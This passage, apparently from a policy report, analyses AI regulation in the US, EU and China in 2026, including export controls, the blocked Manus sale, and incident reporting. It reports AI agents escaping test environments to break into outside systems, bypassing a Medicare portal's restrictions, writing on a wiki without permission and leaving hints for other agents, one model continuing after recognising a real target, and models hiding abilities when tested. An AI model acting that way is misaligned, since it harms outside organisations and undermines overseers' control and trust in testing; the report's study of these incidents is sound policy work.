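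Critics attacked the draft over enforcement and state law. Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill* reports that the draft would override state and local rules on risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports, and would bar any other federal agency from halting a model on its own. In *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argued that Anthropic feared a government that enforced rules against it more than one too weak to enforce them against anybody. A Pentagon ban in February and the forced suspension in June gave the company some grounds for that fear.

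Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, replied that the aim was to have a court block models that combined dangerous capabilities with insufficient safeguards. Mowshowitz reproduces the reply in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. Cimino also promised to revise the wording on state law so that states would keep a role in setting standards for evaluators and in regulating a company's ability to shut down a model.

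Much of the argument was about how Anthropic's draft bill compared with the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July. The Act would require frontier developers to publish information about their models, plan for severe risks, report incidents and submit to review by independent verification organisations, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). It would also let the government halt the deployment of dangerous models, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, quoted by Mowshowitz, called Anthropic's draft "pretty reasonable". He thought it was weaker than the FRONTIER Act on rule-making and emergency shutdowns but better on auditors' access to information.

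These bills mainly cover models and their developers, while Gottheimer and Lawler's Stop Rogue AI Act covers agents already in use. The Office of Rep. Gottheimer's *Gottheimer Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Stop Rogue AI Agents* (2026) says that most organisations can't tell how many unauthorised agents are running on their networks, who built them or what they can access. The bill would set federal standards to help businesses and agencies find and stop such agents. It would not require testing before release, but it would cover the scaffolding and permissions that model reviews leave out.

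Congress had passed none of these bills by mid-November, when Gottheimer was already discussing what the next Congress might do.

### What the EU code requires on autonomy and tools

The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to evaluate them, including by attacking them as an adversary would, and to reduce the risks they find. The European Commission published a code of practice in July 2025 that explains how. Signing is voluntary, but companies that don't sign must show some other way that they meet the Act's requirements.

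Signatories must assess every such model for four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. They must also look for other risks. The code lists features of a model that can create such risks, and many of these features make a model an agent. They include the ability to act autonomously, plan over long periods, use tools such as a computer's screen and keyboard, and evade human oversight. A developer also has to consider which tools the model will have, how closely people will supervise it and how many people will use it.

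The code also requires evaluators to bring out a model's full capabilities by giving it software and tools similar to those it will probably have in use. If customers will run the model as an agent with a web browser, a test in which it only answers questions is not enough. Developers usually must also use independent outside evaluators, except when the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or when no qualified evaluator is available.

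The developer decides in advance what level of risk is acceptable. If a model exceeds that level, the developer must add safeguards, restrict access or hold the model back. The developer then sends the AI Office a report with its reasons for going ahead. The AI Office doesn't have to approve the report before release, so the process is not a licensing system. But since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers and require them to restrict or withdraw a model, a threat developers don't face under voluntary testing in the United States.

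Because developers set their own limits, a company under commercial pressure can set a lenient one. The code requires the company to write down and justify the limit, which at least gives the AI Office something to challenge. The testing duty also covers only the model. The developer of the bank's model would have to test it with typical tools, but the bank would have to check the finished loan agent under the Act's separate rules for high-risk systems, which apply from December 2027.

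### Filing, testing and device approval in China

China's filing requirement first applied to chatbots. Under rules that took effect in August 2023, a company that offers the public a generative AI service capable of influencing opinion must carry out a security assessment and file with the CAC. Officials test the model themselves and can withhold acceptance, so in practice filing works much like a licence.

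The tests mostly measure what a model says rather than what it does. Under TC260's 2024 technical document, companies had to prepare at least 2,000 test questions, and a model had to give acceptable answers to at least 90 per cent of a sample. It also had to refuse at least 95 per cent of a sample of questions that it should not answer, including politically forbidden ones. Such a test can show whether a chatbot repeats a banned slogan, but not whether an agent would delete a customer's files or obey instructions hidden in a payslip.

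For now, an agent built on an accepted chatbot model may have undergone official tests of the language it produces but not of the actions it takes. The filing and testing rules that the Implementation Opinions promise for sensitive sectors could close this gap, but the agencies have not yet decided what an agent must do to pass.

In China, phones already needed a permit to connect to the public telecoms network. The industry ministry's November notice, which Zhou reported, adds tests of preinstalled agents to that permit, so a failed test can keep a phone off the market. This seems to be the only arrangement in force in the United States, the EU or China that makes approval of an agent, as distinct from its model, a condition of sale.

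The ministry could act quickly because it had a permit system to build on, but relying on that system also limited which agents it could cover. A shopping agent that runs on a company's servers and works through a website needs no such permit, although it can spend as much money as one that comes with the phone.

### The case for a licence and the case against

Supporters of licensing point out that a release is hard to undo. If a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, anyone can copy them, and no later order will recall the copies. Even a model that stays on the developer's servers can help someone plan an attack before officials react. Gottheimer argues that private testers lack the staff and security clearances to replace a government review. An evaluator who has never seen classified information about a power grid's weaknesses would struggle to judge how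 much a model could help an attacker exploit them.

A voluntary scheme also lets reckless developers, who most need review, decline it. Careful developers have little to fear from a review and will probably take part. CNA's *AI labs should pass safety review to get US government contracts* describes a compromise that Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed in May 2026, under which companies would have to pass a security review to be eligible for federal contracts. Small companies would be exempt, because the requirement would apply only to developers that spent at least $100 million a year on computing power for training or earned at least $500 million from AI. It would influence companies that wanted to sell to the Pentagon more than those that sold only to consumers.

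In 2023, before opinion in Washington turned against regulation, OpenAI called for licences for powerful models, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*.

Opponents worry first about delay. The longest review under Gottheimer's bill would take two months, about a quarter of the eight-month lead over China that CAISI estimated for the United States. But the review would delay only the release. The developer could keep working on its next model, and the government could already be using the one under review, so the loss would be mainly commercial.

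The risk of political abuse is harder to address. Bullock observed that emergency powers over models would be among the easiest for a president to misuse against a disfavored AI company. An NSA review would add to the risk, because a developer could hardly contest a classified test result in public. Anthropic's requirement of a court order addresses this well but makes quick action difficult. A law could let officials hold back a model for a few weeks on their own authority and require a judge's approval for anything longer.

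A licence to release would also have come too late to prevent the break-ins of summer 2026, which happened while developers were still testing their models. To prevent such break-ins, a government would have to regulate training and internal use, where the Accord relies on the companies' own controls. Licensing would also require reviewers to hold dangerous models and detailed reports on the models' weaknesses, which the Congressional Research Service warns could attract attackers.

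The case for requiring a licence before release is fairly good for the small number of models with serious hacking or weapons capabilities, since reviewers know what to look for and only a few companies would have to wait. The case is much weaker for agents in general, because anyone can build one from a rented model in an afternoon, and an office that had to approve each one would soon be approving them without reading the applications. A bank supervisor who knows lending is better placed than the NSA to decide what evidence to require before a loan agent is deployed.

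### What tests of one model miss

Even a thorough test covers far fewer tasks than agents will perform in use. Suppose agents built on a model take a seriously harmful step once in every 10,000 tasks. Evaluators who run 1,000 tasks have about a 90 per cent chance of seeing no failures. If customers then give these agents a million tasks a day, they can expect about 100 failures daily. To be 95 per cent confident that the true failure rate is below one in 10,000, the evaluators would need to run roughly 30,000 tasks without a failure.

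That calculation holds only if failures are independent and the test resembles real use, and both are doubtful. In the Gray Swan hijacking competition, some attacks that worked on one model also worked on others, so a successful attack could cause thousands of failures in the same hour. Models may also behave better when watched. TC260 has recorded cases in which models hid their abilities when they detected a test.

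Several agents can also cause a harm that none of them causes alone. If five banks rent the same model and it misjudges people with irregular incomes, a freelancer may be unable to borrow from any of them, even though tests of the model would show a tolerable rate of this mistake. Applicants may also have agents, which could send slightly different applications to every bank until one was approved. Each agent would be doing what its owner asked, but the banks' agents would soon be judging applications unlike any in their tests.

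In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he thought AI might be able within six months to a year to direct a large number of agents to seize control of the whole internet, according to New Jersey 101.5's *NJ congressman wants AI safety checks before powerful models go public*. Whether or not that forecast is right, testing a single copy of a model would not reveal how thousands of copies might work together.

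The EU code tells developers to consider whether a model might collude or come into conflict with other AI systems, but it doesn't provide an established way to measure this. Evaluators can put many agents in a simulated market, but they have to guess which companies' agents will be in the real one and what their owners will want.

Gradual release can supply some of the missing evidence. China's notice works a little like this when manufacturers add agents to phones already in use. A bank could let its agent decide one per cent of applications while employees judged the same cases separately, then compare the results before expanding the agent's use. The trial would catch many errors in the bank's own lending, but it would not show what happens to a freelancer once the other four banks have switched to the same model.

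## Export controls and blocked takeovers

The United States has no law that requires a licence before a developer releases an AI model, but two of Anthropic's models needed one for 18 days in June 2026 because the Commerce Department applied export law to them. In April, China's planning commission had cancelled a foreign purchase of an agent company, and in October two Chinese ministries proposed export limits on agents. All these measures concern who may obtain a technology, and a government can use them without assessing whether the technology is safe for the people who already have it.

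### From listing to licence

Export controls usually start with an official list of technologies, often defined by technical thresholds. A company that wants to transfer technology abroad checks whether its product is covered. If it is, the company applies for a licence, naming the recipient and the purpose, and officials allow the transfer, refuse it or attach conditions. American officials can also notify a single company that a particular product needs a licence, even if the product is not on the list. This is faster than listing the technology, but it leaves competitors free to keep exporting similar products.

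American law treats the release of controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States as a "deemed export", so a company may need a licence to share such technology with one of its own engineers.

Investment screening deals with ownership. Officials review a purchase when the buyer notifies them or on their own initiative, and they can approve it, set conditions, prohibit it or order the parties to undo it. Export controls and investment screening overlap because buying a company is one way to get its code and the people who wrote it.

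### China undoes the sale of Manus

Manus is an agent that browses the web, writes reports and does similar tasks. Its developer, Butterfly Effect, had offices in Beijing and Wuhan until summer 2025, when it rebranded Manus as a Singapore company and laid off staff in China, according to ChinaTechNews' *Facebook parent Meta to unwind US$2 billion Manus AI deal* (2026). In late December, Meta announced that it was buying Manus for about $2 billion.

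Chinese regulators began reviewing Meta's acquisition of Manus in January. In March they stopped two Manus co-founders from leaving the country, according to a Financial Times report cited in The Decoder's *China blocks Meta's $2 billion acquisition of AI startup Manus*. On 27 April 2026 the NDRC, China's planning commission, prohibited foreign investment in Manus and ordered the parties to cancel the deal.

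China's legal basis for blocking the deal is only partly clear. The one-line notice referred to "laws and regulations" without elaborating, according to Chan in *China blocks Meta's $2 billion Manus AI deal over tech transfer concerns*. China Policy says the Office of the Foreign Investment Security Review Working Mechanism made the decision, which suggests it was based on China's rules on security reviews of foreign investment. Meta maintained that the purchase had "complied fully with applicable law", according to NPR's *China blocks Meta from acquiring AI startup Manus* (2026).

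By the time of the order, Manus employees had moved into Meta's Singapore offices and investors including Tencent had received their money. Someone briefed on the decision told the Financial Times that a completed deal was hard to unwind and that the order was mainly a warning to others. The companies did unwind the deal. *Meta unwinds Manus AI deal after China order, signaling tighter global scrutiny* (Lee, 2026) reports that Meta had cut its operational and data-sharing ties with Manus by June. In August Manus told users that it was becoming independent again, although Meta's engineers still have the knowledge they gained in between.

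Chan reports that in the weeks before the order, Chinese agencies told other AI developers, including Moonshot AI and StepFun, to reject American capital unless they had explicit approval.

In May, soon after cancelling the sale, the NDRC jointly issued the Implementation Opinions, China's policy for spreading agents through the economy. The two decisions are consistent if officials regard agent companies as national assets to promote at home and keep from a rival. China Policy interprets the order this way. One deal is weak evidence of a whole government's view, but the export list that followed in October supports the same interpretation.

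### The letter to Anthropic

On 12 June 2026 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that it needed a licence before giving any "foreign person", in any country, access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, and that it faced criminal and civil penalties if it did not comply. Bloomberg saw the letter, and The Straits Times carried its report as *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*. The licence requirement also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States, according to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* (2026).

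Lutnick did not explain why the restrictions were necessary. Anthropic believed officials had learned of a jailbreak for Fable 5, meaning a way around the model's safeguards. The company had blocked the model from performing cybersecurity tasks.

Mondaq identifies two legal grounds in the letter. The first is a power to set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The second lets the department require a licence when a product might be diverted to military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. The concern about diversion is narrow compared with the order, which also covered a Canadian engineer in Anthropic's own office.

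The letter also treated access to a model as an export. A customer who uses a model online sends it text and receives text back, but never gets the model itself. Mondaq calls both this use of export law and the department's claim to control an AI model at all novel.

Anthropic said it could not block only foreigners at short notice, so it disabled both models for everyone the same night. It called the order disproportionate and argued that applying the same standard across the industry would stop nearly all new releases. On 26 June a second letter exempted "certain trusted partners" and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5, but not for Fable 5.

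The department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*), and Anthropic began restoring access the next day. This did not settle whether the department may treat online access as an export, so other developers have to allow for receiving a similar letter. Lutnick said his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5" (Gokkoyun, 2026, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*). Less than a month earlier, the White House had ruled out mandatory licences for new models in its order on voluntary testing.

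### China's draft export list

On 16 October 2026 China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies to the country's catalogue of controlled exports. Twenty-three concern AI. Companies could not export six of those at all and would need a licence for the other 17.

The catalogue already has a prohibited part and a restricted part, according to the 2025 version translated by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. The Chinese government has used it in disputes over software before. In 2020 it added algorithms to the list after the first Trump administration threatened to ban TikTok unless an American company bought the app's US business, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026).

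#### Two classes of frontier agent

The draft would prohibit the export of frontier agents used in "highly sensitive" areas. Colville, an analyst at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, lists these as critical information infrastructure, core government affairs and the military. Other frontier agents would need a licence.

According to *Revision of the Technology Export Catalogue*, by the Beijing law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal (2026), the ministries would identify such an agent by whether it can plan, divide up a task, work with other agents, use tools and operate a computer system. The draft also includes measures of how far an agent can carry a task and how often it succeeds. An ordinary product would not need a licence merely because its maker calls it an agent.

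That is more precise than the Implementation Opinions, which set no minimum level of autonomy. But a success rate depends on the tasks and on the software around the model, so a company might keep an agent off the list by choosing harder tests. How the sensitive areas are defined could matter even more. Chinese cybersecurity law counts finance among the sectors with critical information infrastructure, so a frontier loan agent built for the core systems of a large state bank might fall under the ban, while a similar agent built for shops would need only a licence.

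The draft would also prohibit exports of AI that is good at writing malicious code, escaping sandboxes or copying itself, according to Colville. TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee, associates these abilities with loss of control.

#### Thresholds for frontier models

A frontier model's weights, source code and other core technology would need a licence if the model met any one of three tests:

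- Its developer used at least 10^26 computing operations to train it.
- It has at least two trillion parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts.
- It ranks among the world's top ten on a measure such as performance, usage, safety or training efficiency.

No model would meet the computing test for now. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) cites estimates that the largest Chinese training runs used about a fifth of the threshold. Four Chinese models pass the size test, including Moonshot's Kimi K3, but a developer could avoid it by keeping a model just under two trillion parameters. The ranking test is the broadest and the hardest to predict. The draft doesn't name a ranking body, and a cheap model with many users could qualify on usage alone.

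A model of any size can fall under the controls because of its training data. The controls would prohibit exports of models trained on "core data", the most sensitive class in Chinese law. Models trained on the less sensitive "important data" would need a licence, unless the data were lawfully public or made up no more than 0.1 per cent of the total and the developer met several further conditions.

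#### Public technology and automatic licences

The ministries would exempt technology that is already public through open-source release or academic papers. For the rest, much depends on how a company supplies the model. The commerce ministry set out the main cases in answers to the press that ITHome reproduced:

| How a Chinese company supplies a restricted model | Proposed treatment |
| --- | --- |
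| Online access, through an app, a website or a programming interface | Outside the controls on models |
| Lightweight version on a user's device | Outside the controls on models |
| New open-source release | Automatic licence |
| Full model on the company's own cloud abroad | Automatic licence |
| Weights handed to a foreign customer | Ordinary licence |

Suppose a European bank wants to build its loan agent on one of these models. The Chinese developer needs no export licence if the bank sends applicants' payslips to the developer's servers, but it must apply for one if the bank asks for the weights so that it can keep the payslips on its own servers. The rule makes sense for protecting Chinese technology, but it favours the arrangement that is worse for applicants' privacy.

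An automatic licence is supposed to let a company export as soon as it has reported the transfer, but Colville points out that there is no procedure for this yet in technology exports. For imports of goods, an automatic licence usually takes ten working days.

#### What is already in force

The prohibitions and licences were still proposals when the comment period closed on 15 November. Jincheng Tongda & Neal described them as a draft in an article posted two days later, but the article was based on documents published by 17 October.

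Since 16 October companies have had to register before they export any of the 40 technologies, even if the transfer had already begun. The duty applies when they sell a technology abroad, license it for use abroad or pass control of it to a foreign owner, and the ministry can add other cases. ChinaTalk finds no precedent for this in earlier revisions of the catalogue and argues that the rule on foreign owners "effectively codifies the Manus case". On that reading, a company could no longer avoid the controls by moving its headquarters to Singapore. The National's *China targets AI technology exports with new controls* (2026) quotes Ting Peng, a trade lawyer in Shenzhen, who for the same reason advises companies to check planned acquisitions and licensing deals.

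According to the state, the early cases went smoothly. ITHome's *DeepSeek and MiniMax Complete Registration* reported on 23 October that a state broadcaster's social media channel said DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and then completed an open-source release and overseas licensing.

#### Security or commercial advantage?

The commerce ministry gave safety and security reasons for the AI controls. Its spokesperson, quoted in Global Times' *China’s proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety*, said that malicious groups could use some of the technologies to attack infrastructure, and that oversight would help keep AI under human control. These reasons explain the ban on hacking tools well but are less convincing for the chip designs and solar cell technology on the same list.

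ChinaTalk divides the AI controls into those that protect intellectual property and those that protect state security, and places agents between the two. The draft's two classes of agent fall on either side of this division. An agent built for a defence ministry could reveal how the ministry's systems work, which is a good reason to keep it in China. Requiring an export licence for a leading commercial agent mostly protects a Chinese company's lead, so in that case the ministries are using a security power for industrial policy.

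### Europe's slower approach

The EU has considered similar steps for AI in general. In January 2025 the European Commission recommended that member states review their companies' investments abroad in AI, semiconductors and quantum technology, partly to find out whether sensitive know-how was leaking. In December 2025 EU negotiators agreed on a law that would make every member state screen foreign investment in certain sensitive fields, including AI. The Commission can comment on a takeover, but the national government decides. Since January 2022 Britain has required buyers of some AI companies to notify the government.

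EU export law requires licences for listed products with both civilian and military uses. The list has no category for agents, but it includes software specially designed to operate hacking tools, so a purpose-built hacking agent might need a licence. Software in the public domain is exempt, much as it is in the Chinese draft. A member state can demand a licence for an unlisted product on public security grounds. This power is the nearest European equivalent to Lutnick's letter, but it is unclear whether any government has considered applying it to an AI model.

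### Published models and online access

Export licensing can't restrict a model's weights once the developer has published them. The US AI Diffusion Framework of January 2025 therefore applied its weight controls only to certain advanced closed models, according to a translation by the Chinese think tank CCID. The Trump administration rescinded the framework that May.

New open releases are the difficult case for China, because its companies publish many of their best models. If the licences really are automatic, an American company can download weights it would have needed a licence to buy. The controls would still protect what developers keep private, such as training code, but they would do little to keep the models in China.

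Colville thinks the ministries mainly want to monitor releases, and that they have also gained the power to delay or block one later. This seems the best explanation for a licence that everyone is meant to get. Under such a licence, open publication would continue only as long as officials allowed it. The exemption for public technology gives developers a reason to hurry, because anything they publish before the final list appears stays exempt. DeepSeek released DeepInfer, software that makes models cheaper to run, four days after the announcement, though there is no evidence that the draft sped up the release.

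Online access is easier to control because the developer can switch it off. Lutnick's letter made two leading models unavailable worldwide within a day. Blocking only foreign users is much harder, because they can borrow an American's account or buy access through a reseller. Customers who lost access to Fable 5 could also download a Chinese model that the letter did not cover.

The American letter treated online access as an export, while the Chinese draft mostly does not restrict it. The difference follows from what each government wanted to prevent. Someone planning to attack a power grid only needs to use a capable model, so controlling the weights alone would not stop them, whereas a competitor who wants to copy the model needs the weights or the code. Apart from its ban on specialised hacking tools, the Chinese draft is therefore better suited to protecting technology than to preventing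 the attacks that the commerce ministry described.

Controls on access are probably most useful when they are brief and apply to a closed model with unusual hacking ability. A delay of a few weeks can let defenders repair their systems first, and the June exemption gave American organisations that run critical infrastructure access to Mythos 5. Foreign hospitals and power companies had to wait, although attackers can reach them just as easily.

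### Harm from agents already in use

If an Ohio bank's loan agent wrongly refuses applicants in Ohio, the bank exports nothing, so export officials have no reason to examine the agent, however many people it turns away. The Chinese registration form would not reveal such mistakes either. According to the Hong Kong news service ET Net, companies mainly have to report the technology's sender, recipient, destination, intended use and expected price.

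The controls can also cause harm. If the bank had built its loan agent on Fable 5, the agent would have stopped working on the night of 12 June, and applicants would have waited until employees or another model took over. When Manus separated from Meta, it told some users that it would delete the data they had generated since 29 December and gave them until 23 August to copy it. Neither government had accused the agents of harming such applicants or users.

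Loss of control is the only danger from deployed agents that the Chinese ministry cited. A ban on exporting AI that copies itself could keep it away from a careless foreign buyer, but it would not stop a Chinese developer from building such a system and losing control of it at home. OpenAI was still testing the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July. Export licensing also cannot stop an agent that escapes onto the internet from reaching computers in other countries.

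## Incident reports, investigations and lawsuits

Export controls do little once an agent has entered someone else's computers, but a government can still require the developer to report what happened, demand its records, fine it or take it to court. In 2026, officials had four cases in which they could try these powers, all involving OpenAI or Anthropic agents.

### Four incidents

On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that agents it was testing had escaped from a supposedly isolated environment and broken into Hugging Face. They used stolen credentials and a previously unknown software flaw, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). California says about 700 agents took part over two and a half days, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026).

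The disclosure led Anthropic to check its own records. *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (Hamit, 2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which its models had entered the systems of three outside organisations. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error involving its testing partner, Irregular, had left a connection open. In the worst case, a model came across a real company with the same name as the exercise's fictional target and got into a database of several hundred records. It eventually recognised that the system was probably real but carried on. Another model stopped when it reached the same conclusion about its target. By late September Anthropic had reported a fourth case.

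The DseWiki incident began in May on a German site that software developers write and edit together. ABC Color reports that four outside researchers counted 14,666 edits by 3,103 agents that identified themselves as OpenAI systems. The agents used the site to store results, pass on answers and leave hints for later agents. The Brussels Times reports that they had permission to read the site but not to write on it, and gives a higher count of about 18,000 messages.

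In the Australian case, an OpenAI agent was looking for figures on public spending on medicines during an internal test on 18 June when a Medicare statistics portal blocked access to some of the information. The agent got around the restriction, according to TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* (2026), and wrote files to an internal server. It saw aggregate statistics and internal file names that were not public, according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took 'way too long'*. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had opened patient records.

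| Incident | When it happened | Who made it public |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic's models enter three organisations | From April 2026 | Anthropic, 30 July |
| OpenAI's agents occupy DseWiki | 11 May to 2 July | Four outside researchers, 4 September |
| An OpenAI agent breaches the Medicare portal | 18 June | The Australian prime minister, late September |
| OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face | July | OpenAI, 21 July |

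Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that two of the organisations Anthropic contacted had not detected its models, and that Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, wanted to know why government systems had missed the breach. These cases are the best argument for requiring developers to report such events, because the developer may be the only one who knows about them.

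OpenAI discovered the breach on 11 August, 54 days after it happened, and notified the Australian government 30 days later by emailing a public mailbox for reporting security flaws. It attributed the 30-day delay to checking the facts. Within three days of discovering its incidents, Anthropic told the organisations it had identified, although by then the earliest incident was about three months old.

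### How officials classified the same facts

The European Commission treats these events as losses of control. When its spokesman Thomas Regnier confirmed that OpenAI had reported the DseWiki case, he said it was "not the first time that control over AI agents has been lost". The Commission described the subject of its scientific panel's special meeting on 9 October as "incidents of loss of control of models".

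Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, saw a product safety problem. According to TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*, she said that competition might lead companies to sell products they had not tested enough, and that some developers had been unable to control their own services. In remarks carried by cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*, she said that companies' warnings that AI might wipe out humanity could be partly marketing, but that a company that calls its system very dangerous should not put it on the market.

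US federal bodies describe these incidents differently. Jay Clayton, the intelligence director who leads the White House task force on AI, spoke of a company's responsibility for its product. NIST and two security agencies wrote practices for agents that take harmful actions nobody told them to take. The Justice Department set up its own task force to deal with "misuse", a term that fits these incidents badly because nobody had told the agents to attack outsiders.

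California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, blames OpenAI's management for the Hugging Face attack. He called it the predictable result of a culture that put growth before safety and rejected "science fiction fantasies of rogue AI systems run amok", according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. Australia's acting prime minister, Richard Marles, said the agent had "scaled the fence", and the government set up a task force that will consider whether anyone broke the law. In China, the standards committee TC260 lists model escapes among the inherent flaws of AI models.

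OpenAI called the Hugging Face attack a "warning shot" for the world. Anthropic described its cases as closer to an "operational failure" than to a failure of the models' alignment. That description is fair for the open internet connection and the false instructions, but less convincing for the model that recognised a real company's system and kept attacking it.

These descriptions overlap and differ mostly in who is held responsible and for what. A regulator who sees a loss of control will ask how the developer contains its models. Bonta has to show what OpenAI's managers knew and what they told the public. An Australian prosecutor would probably need to find a person or company with the state of mind the offence requires.

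### The duty to report in the EU

Article 55 of the AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to record serious incidents and report them, along with possible remedies, to the AI Office "without undue delay". The code of practice, which both OpenAI and Anthropic have signed, adds deadlines that run from when a signatory learns that its model was involved: two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach and up to 15 for some other harms.

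It is doubtful that the DseWiki case required a report. Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, compares the case with the Act's definition of a serious incident. Nobody died, critical infrastructure kept running, and no published evidence points to a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights. The agents filled a dormant website with chatter, which falls well short of serious damage to property. The Commission confirmed receiving a report but would not say when it arrived, and it has not named the article under which OpenAI filed it.

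Hennis' reading seems right, and it exposes a weakness in the definition. The incident, in which thousands of agents wrote where they had no permission and left hints for others, is useful evidence of how such systems behave together. But the definition depends on harm, so the most informative events may not meet it. The code partly makes up for this, because under it developers should consider "near misses", a term absent from the Act, when they identify and reassess risks. They don't have to report every near miss to the AI Office.

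The code also states that a report "is not an admission of wrongdoing", which gives a company less reason to argue that an embarrassing event was not serious enough to report.

A single mistaken refusal by a loan agent would not meet the definition, but a pattern of refusals that discriminated by ethnic origin might, because it would breach laws protecting fundamental rights. The bank would first have to recognise the pattern, which could be hard because a refusal causes no visible malfunction and a refused applicant cannot see how the agent treated everyone else.

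### Requests for information and fines

The Commission gained the power to enforce these duties on 2 August 2026 and sent its first formal requests for information in late August. A request must state its legal basis, purpose and deadline, and the Commission can fine a company for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers, as Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains. If the answers are insufficient, the AI Office can evaluate the model.

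Virkkunen said that about ten companies with the most advanced models received requests about safety and another group received questions about copyright, TVN24 reported. The recipients included OpenAI, Anthropic and some Chinese companies. The safety requests covered security, testing by outside experts and the monitoring of models in use. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the security questions included whether models run in environments they cannot break out of. In Dublin on 14 October, Virkkunen presented the requests as the start of enforcement.

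The Commission had at first relied on cooperation. Officials said on 31 July that both companies had briefed them before disclosing the incidents publicly (The Indian Express, *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*). The companies later handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found them insufficient (Constantin, Euronews, *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*, 2026).

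On 6 November the AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions, this time about the incidents themselves. According to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), Virkkunen told journalists in Lisbon that the Commission had received incident reports but lacked an overall picture. She said it had learned of some cases from the press, and she thought the companies sometimes did not know what their own agents were doing. According to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* (2026), published on 25 November, the scientific panel helped write the questions, which cover every case in which a model escaped containment, whether it affected the EU, and what the company has changed since.

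Virkkunen said in Lisbon that requests for information are the first step and that an investigation could follow, though several news reports call the requests themselves an investigation. By early December the Commission had announced no fine or formal finding.

A fine for breaking the rules on general-purpose models can reach €15 million or 3 per cent of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a developer with €20 billion in turnover, the maximum would be €600 million. All four incidents took place before 2 August, when the Commission gained the power to fine developers, although the developers' duties had begun a year earlier. The Commission would have a stronger case for fining a company over anything it has done since, such as reporting late or giving an incomplete answer.

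### Does the Act cover models under test?

The AI Act does not apply to research, testing or development before a provider places a model on the market. Some lawyers argue that this exemption leaves the Commission without authority over the incidents, since the agents were being tested. A Commission official replied that the Commission would not apply the rules during testing, but that they would apply once a model left the test environment and affected the EU market, which the official said had happened with Hugging Face. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, which quotes the reply, calls it a broad interpretation that could lead to the first legal battles over the Act.

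The wording supports the lawyers. The exemption ends when a provider puts a model on the market, and an agent that escapes from a laboratory has not been put on the market. The exemption is also sensible, because a university or start-up should be able to experiment without first preparing the documents that the Act requires for a finished product.

The Act's exemption does not cover tests in real-world conditions, but this probably does not help the Commission much. The Act defines such tests as deliberate trials of a system, for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory, and OpenAI did not set out to test its agents on Hugging Face.

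A better argument for the Commission is that some of the models may already have been on sale. CBS News reports that one of the two models in the Hugging Face attack was never released to the public, which suggests that the other was. Two of Anthropic's three models, Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Mythos 5, were commercial, while the third was a research model that the company did not intend to release. If a model was available in the EU when its developer ran the test, the developer could hardly claim that the test came before the model reached the market. The provider also had to assess risks from both the model's development and its use. So the dates of each test and each release could matter more than where the agent went.

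On this reading, the Commission's case is weakest for models that nobody outside the company can use. This is worrying because developers often run their most capable models internally before anyone else sees them. The official's interpretation would avoid this problem by looking at who was affected. I expect that interpretation to be challenged, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle it.

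The location of the harm is another difficulty for the Commission. The DseWiki incident had the clearest European victim but seems to have caused little damage. The Medicare breach may have been more serious, but it happened in Australia, so the Commission would have to rely on what the case revealed about OpenAI's safeguards in general.

### California's lawsuit

On 16 November Bonta sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court, making two claims under California laws that long predate AI agents.

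The first is under the Unfair Competition Law, which bars unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. California accuses OpenAI of misleading the public about the safety of its testing and of letting agents enter other organisations' systems without authorisation. To prove deception, the state must show the company's statements were likely to mislead people. California argues that OpenAI promised strict controls and constant oversight while ignoring or missing signs that agents were escaping.

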